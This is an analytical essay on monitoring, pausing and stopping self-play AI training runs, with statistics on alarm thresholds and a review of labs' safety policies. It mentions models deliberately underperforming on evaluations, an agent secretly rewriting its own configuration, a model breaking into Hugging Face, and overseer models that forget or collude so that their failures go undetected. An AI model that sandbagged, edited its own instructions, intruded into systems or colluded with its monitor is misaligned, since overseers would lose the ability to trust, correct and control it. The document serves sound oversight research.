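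Every test also relies on the model doing its best. A model that recognises a test could hold back. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats awareness of being evaluated and deliberate underperformance as a separate topic in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A sudden drop in a model's score on a dangerous-capability test during otherwise steady growth would be a reason to examine the answers themselves.

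### Compute per gain and turning points

Dividing the compute used by the points gained shows whether learning has become more efficient. If a run needs 1,000 GPU-hours for each of its first three 100-point gains and 500 for the fourth, something other than a larger budget has probably sped it up. A learner usually needs more compute for each gain as it improves, so a sustained fall is notable.

This measure misses faster growth that comes from added hardware. If the developer doubles the hardware and the run gains points twice as fast, the compute per point stays the same, but the run saturates the reference tests twice as quickly. The overseer therefore needs to track growth per week as well as growth per GPU-hour. Any fault in the scale also distorts the measure. On METR's time horizons, the compute needed for each tenfold increase would appear to fall as a model crossed the range that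 Fithian found to be flat.

Change-point detection estimates when a trend changed. One common method fits two straight lines that meet at a bend, tries every possible date for the bend, and compares the slopes on either side. The main difficulty is that a change takes time to become distinguishable from noise. Suppose the score on a fresh reference test has been rising by 2 points a week, each score has a standard error of 3 points, and the growth rate then doubles. After one week, the score is on average only 2 points above the old trend. The excess takes three weeks to reach two standard errors, and by then the score has risen by an average of 12 points, which would have taken six weeks at the old rate.

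An alarm set at two standard errors goes off by chance in 2.3 per cent of checks. Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70 per cent. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts this to 7 per cent, but the average excess then takes about five weeks to reach the threshold. Combining several weeks of results reduces both the chance of a false alarm and the delay, though no method avoids the trade-off between them.

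Different measures can also date an acceleration differently. Growth in Epoch AI's index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Epoch AI regards the two results as consistent and links both to the rise of models trained to reason at length. But measures that differ by six months are too imprecise to trace an acceleration to a particular change in a six-week training run.

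A total can grow at an increasing rate even if the growth rate of each part is constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of AI company revenue. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased. An average over many skills can accelerate in the same way, as the fastest-growing skill makes up more of it. Plotting each skill separately would show whether any of them has sped up.

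### The pace of whole research programmes

The best current evidence of faster growth comes from companies' entire research programmes. METR worked for eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

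The estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine only the weaker part of the case.

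Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outside observer who can test only public models will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance was responsible for about 80 per cent of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the share is less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress is 2.1 times as fast. If research compute also quadruples, progress is four times as fast, and how much of that to credit to AI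 depends partly on definition.

Cotra (2026) draws a more alarming conclusion from similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Researchers' ideas are only one source of better models, and their labour is only one input to those ideas. To double overall progress, AI would therefore have to multiply their labour roughly four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold now that the easier discoveries have been made. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed exponents, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a multiplier of about 12.

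Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. The company attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Both statements can be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate.

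Companies also disagree about what to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

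Kaplan's objection is especially relevant to self-play, which normally comes after pretraining. A proposer-solver run could transform a model without changing its recorded pretraining loss. A limit on that loss could even encourage such runs, since reinforcement learning would become the main way left to improve models.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of one autocurriculum. A capability index gets a new point only when there is a new model, and each model reflects changes in data, compute, staff and several kinds of training. Self-play may have contributed a great deal to Anthropic's acceleration, or nothing. Progress within a single run could also speed up and level off between two models without visibly bending the index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people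 oversee its agents and how the company allocates compute. Even these figures would identify a self-play run only if the company broke them down by training method.

The programme-level evidence gives some idea of how long recognition takes. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published 16 weeks after that date, even though the reviewers had far better access than most outsiders get. A run that gained 200 Elo points a week would have gained 3,200 in that time.

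### Does past stagnation make runaway growth unlikely?

The history of competitive coevolution gives serious reason to doubt that open-ended training will lead to runaway capability growth. For more than thirty years, most of the competitive runs that researchers have studied closely have cycled, disengaged or stalled. The causes, such as mismatched opponents and faulty checks, also apply to newer methods. Even with a strict gate, Pu and colleagues' language model almost ran out of new tasks to train on. In their survey, Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse, compute and the need for outside checks still limit open-ended self-improvement.

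The same survey contains reasons to treat that conclusion cautiously. Nearly all the papers study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the results, so they provide little evidence about loops that also change their own standard. Outsiders can see only what the leading laboratories publish about their work. Chen and colleagues also found that measurement of self-improvement good enough for governance was the least developed part of the field. Few people have been in a position to record runaway growth, so the lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence that it has not occurred.

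Many of the recorded failures also came from small experiments. Nolfi and Floreano's robots, for instance, had very simple controllers and improved for longer in richer conditions. In hide-and-seek, runs that learned from batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples never converged, while runs with 32,000 or more reached the fourth phase. A researcher with a smaller budget would have recorded another stalled autocurriculum. Self-play also most needs answers that a program can check, and much of mathematics and programming provides them.

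Competitive runs have usually stopped improving eventually, but they can improve so quickly before then that an overseer loses track of them, as the first 34 hours of hide-and-seek suggest. If a run gains 200 Elo points a week for five weeks and then stalls for good, a monthly test would still come too late to follow its progress.

Even if none of 100 comparable runs had shown runaway capability growth, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a developer that started 50 such runs a year would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one runaway. The number of past runs that resemble a large language model in self-play is probably well below 100, and more experiments with small robots would not add to that number.

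People can also be slow to notice changes that are not hidden. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Its users noticed the change in behaviour two weeks later, although the evidence had been in a readable file throughout. OpenClaw was a deployed agent, not a self-play run, and its capabilities had not necessarily grown.

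Past experiments give good reason to expect any given run to stall, particularly one with a small world or a weak check. But they are a weak basis for testing less often, because the runs most likely to avoid a stall are the ones least like past experiments: those with a strong starting model, a reliable checker and plenty of compute.

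## Rules for checking, pausing and stopping a run

Frequent testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. Pausing a run costs money, and people who want it to continue can usually find a reason to think an alarm is false. The overseer should therefore write down beforehand which results will lead to a pause and who can order one.

### An order of work

The table sets out one possible order. Its last column shows which steps rest on experiments and which are only proposals.

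| Stage | Step | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Keep reference tests outside the training loop | Strong. Scores inside the loop missed cycles, stalls and collapses in many experiments |
| Before the run | Arrange to save old versions, opponents and tasks | Strong. Nobody can replay a run's history without them |
| Before the run | Fix the thresholds and name who decides | Proposal, borrowed from ordinary statistical practice |
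| During the run | Test after set amounts of compute | Proposal |
| During the run | Log the gap between reward and accuracy | Moderate. It gave early warning in experiments with one small model |
| After an alarm | Pause and repeat the test on fresh problems | Proposal, supported by the arithmetic below |
| After an alarm | Restart from before the fault began | Weak. The evidence comes from a toy game |
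| After an alarm | Tighten the task filter | Moderate for preventing a collapse, none for repairing one |
| After an alarm | Stop for good | Proposal |

A saved checkpoint has to contain the model's parameters, any store of past tasks, the archive of opponents, the internal state of the training procedure and the random seeds. In a system like *Absolute Zero*, past tasks serve as examples for new ones, so an old model restored alongside the current store would start learning from the faulty tasks again. Sheth and colleagues count poor reproducibility among the main risks of open-ended systems, because small early differences can grow into large ones.

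### When to check

Checks should be scheduled by compute used rather than by time, since a developer who doubles the hardware gets twice as much training between weekly tests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about OpenAI's first safety framework (2023), reports that the company would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute also counts gains from better algorithms. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended the short interval on the grounds that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged within a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous change could conceivably happen within a threefold increase or less.

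A rule that requires a test each time compute doubles works badly for self-play. Suppose a developer spends 10 units of compute on pretraining and then 4 on self-play. The total rises only from 10 to 14, so the rule requires no test during self-play unless the developer counts that stage as unusually efficient. Counting from the start of self-play helps at first, but each interval between tests is then as long as all the self-play before it, so equal intervals are safer.

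The interval between tests also determines how early a warning has to come. Suppose a run could gain up to 400 Elo points a week, the overseer tests it weekly, the results take three days, and the decision takes one more. In the worst case, the run passes the warning level just after a test and trains for another 11 days, gaining about 630 points. The warning level therefore has to be at least 630 points below the level the developer wants to avoid. Pausing training during the tests and the decision would reduce this margin to 400 points. If the overseer also tested twice as often, the margin would fall to 200 points.

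### What a stricter threshold costs

If a check has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent checks is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. The table shows how much delay a stricter threshold adds. Its last two columns give the first check at which the average gap between the score and the old trend has passed the threshold after growth speeds up. The gap widens by half a standard error per check in the fast case and by a tenth in the slow case.

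| False-alarm rate per check | At least one in 100 checks | Threshold in standard errors | Checks needed, fast change | Checks needed, slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 1.64 | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 63% | 2.33 | 5 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.09 | 7 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3.72 | 8 | 38 |

Going from the second row to the last costs three checks if the change is fast and 14 if it is slow.

Repeating the test after an alarm is usually better than setting a stricter threshold. If the overseer extends the pause only when two independent tests both pass the 1 per cent threshold, the false-alarm rate per check is 0.01 per cent, the same as in the last row. When the true gap is 2.33 standard errors, both tests raise the alarm 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a single test with the strict threshold. Repeating the test adds little work, because a healthy run needs a repeat after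 only about one in 100 checks. The repeat has to use fresh problems, because a version that happens to suit the first set would probably set off the alarm again on the same problems.

The number of false alarms an overseer can tolerate depends on the response each one triggers. In a 100-day run, a six-hour pause takes up 0.25 per cent of the time and a two-week pause takes up 14 per cent. The first response should therefore be short and automatic, which also allows a looser threshold. Keeping it short matters more when the overseer tracks several measures, because their false alarms add up. Ten independent measures, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce about ten false alarms in 100 checks.

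### After the alarm

Even a good test raises many false alarms when real problems are rare. If one check in 100 coincides with a real problem, and the test catches 80 per cent of those problems but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks, fewer than half of its alarms are real. After an alarm, the overseer should first repeat the test and look for faults in it, then read a sample of recent tasks and solutions, and only then take expensive steps such as training a new challenger.

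Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing how predictable open-ended search is by running a search for a fixed time, copying it into several runs with different random seeds, and seeing how far the copies diverge. The same method could help diagnose a fault. After an alarm, an overseer could make four copies of a checkpoint from before the trouble and run each with a different random seed. If all four develop the same fault, the cause probably lies in the set-up, and restarting without changing anything will waste compute. If only one does, the fault may have been bad luck.

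Yu and colleagues propose two responses that would not end the run. In the first, the evaluator would periodically re-score a random sample of the training data, and the program would hold back the batch if the new scores differed from the old ones by more than a preset margin. In the second, the program would block the source of any data that showed signs of poisoning and return to a secure checkpoint. They report no experiments on either idea. The sample need not be large: if 5 per cent of tasks are bad, a sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. But re-scoring finds only tampering and random errors, because an evaluator that repeats a mistake will give the same score again. People or a different checker should therefore mark part of the sample.

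If faulty tasks are the cause, the overseer should return to a checkpoint from before those tasks entered the data and then tighten the filter. Pu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a strict gate prevents an early collapse, but it may not restore a skill the model has already lost. After the rollback, the next few checks should come sooner, as they should after a change of opponents.

The rule for stopping a run permanently is harder to define. A developer could reasonably do so if the same fault returns after two restarts, if the run reaches a capability for which the developer has no safeguards, or if nobody has a test left that the system can fail. Lack of progress is a weaker reason. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, a system that searches for useful programs, which needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins. A developer may sensibly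 stop a stalled run to save money, but a stall doesn't show that the run would have stayed harmless.

### Why an approval should expire

A passed test applies to the system only at the time of the test. This is the central point of a position paper by Sheth and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They define the risk of a future product as the harm an observer expects from it, given everything the observer has seen so far. The product counts as acceptably safe if that risk is no higher than a limit, ε. Certification fails if one product is within the limit and a later one exceeds it.

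The formula judges both products with the knowledge available at the same moment, so taken literally it describes an observer who can already foresee the later harm. An overseer has more to fear from a later product that looks safe now but turns out to be unsafe. The definition also doesn't show that failures are likely, since a product can be both hard to predict and harmless. But even if failures are unlikely, an approval should cover a stated amount of compute and then lapse if later products may differ in ways that nobody can foresee.

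Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, the autonomous agent that edited its own configuration file. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and a library of more than 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that a fast-growing project can have poor security, but not that the speed was responsible, because there is no slower project to compare it with.

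Pu and colleagues' coding experiments also provide a counterexample to "necessarily", because the strict gate kept out invalid tasks and produced a far more capable model than no gate. A developer who hasn't yet taken such steps can improve safety without losing anything. The trade-off is more plausible once the easy improvements have been made and further safety requires people to read more tasks or the run to wait for tests.

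Sheth and colleagues propose a budget for novelty or complexity, which would limit how much each product may differ from the one before. Small changes can still add up, so if each new program may change 5 per cent of its predecessor's lines, the whole original could be gone after 20 steps. Such a budget limits the pace of change and gives people time to check, but only a limit on the distance from a fixed starting point would restrict where the run can go. Sheth and colleagues also propose a version of this, in which the search stays close to behaviour already known to be safe.

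Both limits need a measure of distance, and the obvious measures can be misleading. In Cartlidge and Bullock's rock-paper-scissors machines, for example, a small mutation could change behaviour completely. Sheth and colleagues present these limits as research directions, so an overseer who adopts one should treat it as an experiment.

### Can anyone steer an open-ended search?

The designer of an open-ended search controls its products only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In a proposer-solver loop, for example, the designer wants better reasoning, the algorithm rewards tasks that the solver sometimes fails, and the proposer may write long "or" statements. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules and then has to see how people respond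 to them.

Two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology illustrate the tension between creativity and control. In one, researchers study whatever they like and share everything, so they make rapid progress but may also publish instructions for making a weapon. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what and who may know about it, which prevents some accidents but also prevents most discoveries. Nobody knows how to design a system with the benefits of both.

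The evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can control what evolution has made. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest damaged the ecosystem without affecting the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations" and leave open whether the tension between control and creativity can be resolved.

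The overseer of a training run can undo a mistake by restoring a checkpoint, which the people who released the toads could not do. This works only while the system and its products stay inside the training environment, and it doesn't help if merely running a product causes the harm. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose benchmarks in which a search has to find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one, such as a robot controller that drives into a wall.

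Sheth and colleagues answer three objections to their call for caution. One is that groups of agents will develop cooperative behaviour by themselves. They reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not last when the run is longer or less constrained. The history of coevolution supports them, since two sides can settle into an arrangement that suits both but is useless to the engineer. Another objection is that open-ended search helps find a model's weaknesses. They accept this but point out that the same search can create failures that are harder to predict.

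The third objection is that limits on open-ended systems may not work, or may remove what makes the systems useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions. This answers the worry about lost benefits, but analysis alone won't make ineffective limits work. The better answer is that people can pause a run without having to steer it.

### Overseers that learn alongside the system

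Sheth and colleagues suggest that overseers should change with the system they watch, and might even be open-ended themselves. Their motive is sound, because a fixed monitor, like a fixed test, becomes less effective over time. But an overseer trained this way becomes another competitor in the coevolution. Its score depends on what the system currently does, so it can fail in the same ways as the others.

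An overseer trained only on the system's current faults could cycle. Once the system stops making a certain type of mistake, training no longer rewards the overseer for recognising it. The overseer may then lose the ability to do so, and the system could later be rewarded again for making that mistake.

The system and the overseer could also disengage. If the system's faults become too subtle, every version of the overseer misses all of them and gets the same score.

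Collusion between an overseer and the system it monitors depends on their rewards, and neither has to intend it. If the overseer is rewarded more when training goes smoothly, both benefit when it raises no alarms. Pollack and Blair's teacher, who gets a good evaluation for asking easy questions, is in the same position.

These failures can look like success from inside the training loop. In the invented example below, the overseer flags 1 per cent of tasks in every case. People then test it on 100 planted faults that it has never trained on, 50 of an old type and 50 of a recent type.

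| What has happened | Old faults caught | Recent faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The system really makes fewer mistakes | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Cycling has made the overseer forget | 14 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| The system has outgrown the overseer | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| The two have come to collude | 9 of 50 | 7 of 50 |

The planted faults provide an outside standard that the loop lacks on its own. Real results would be less clear-cut, and severe forgetting could look like collusion. Even with a learning overseer, people still have to keep writing new faults and keep the results out of the overseer's training.

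Sheth and colleagues do not report testing the proposal. The closest evidence is discouraging, since the Go program trained against successive attackers still lost most of its games to a new attacker. A cautious compromise is to freeze the overseer for each stretch of compute, test it on the planted faults, and update it only between stretches, keeping the old version for comparison.

### What developers have promised

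Developers' own policies are the main source of rules for pausing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three of these policies, which set conditions for halting development and typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company will not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Fortune (2026) quotes a promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards and security standards, which is a weaker condition than having them in place.

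The Critical threshold most relevant to runaway growth is the one for AI self-improvement. It applies if OpenAI has a superhuman AI research scientist, or if AI produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both conditions would be met too late. At one generation every four weeks, roughly three new generations would appear in three months, before the second condition applied. The article proposes halting development when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches two months. That limit would be reached earlier, but estimates of long time horizons are so imprecise that people could argue for months about whether a model had reached it.

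OpenAI had to apply its policy in August 2026. It announced after tests of Astra, a model then in development, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller ones, and it continued some Astra training under stricter security. Small runs may be a poor guide to large ones in self-play, since the smallest model in the *Absolute Zero* experiments levelled off while larger ones kept improving.

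### Monitoring, vetoes and outside access

Before August, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools. The company now requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as its Sol model. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers.

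OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A run that gains 200 Elo points a week gains only about one point in the hour allowed for issuing and checking an alert. Most of the delay in stopping runaway growth comes from running the capability tests and interpreting the results.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The aim is eventually a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines:

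- another member of staff writes a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it;
- each of the senior leaders who review the argument can veto the run;
- training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time;
- the company keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents did, and gives auditors enough access to check the argument.

The automatic pause is a good rule for any run because the run then stops by default when people are asleep or disagree. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them. A safety case for training has to describe a system that keeps changing, so it needs an expiry date as much as a test result does.

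Anthropic's first policy likewise committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews can correct the company's reasoning, but they are too slow to stop a run that is speeding up.

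### What the law reaches

Legal duties apply mainly to finished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, covers models deployed externally. It also covers some internal use, where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so some of the limits on training come from a policy the company can rewrite.

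Some European rules apply during training. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, or when they know that it will. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also calls for lighter tests at trigger points, which can include amounts of training compute. Developers choose these points, so they could schedule a test during a self-play stage or run the whole stage without one.

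None of these policies or laws sets requirements specific to autocurricula. They don't require a developer to play new versions against saved ones, record how many proposed tasks pass the gate, or test again after changing how a run picks its opponents. OpenAI's monitors detect conduct such as unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour. They wouldn't flag a solver that kept returning to the same strategies for a month, or one that started learning mathematics twice as fast.
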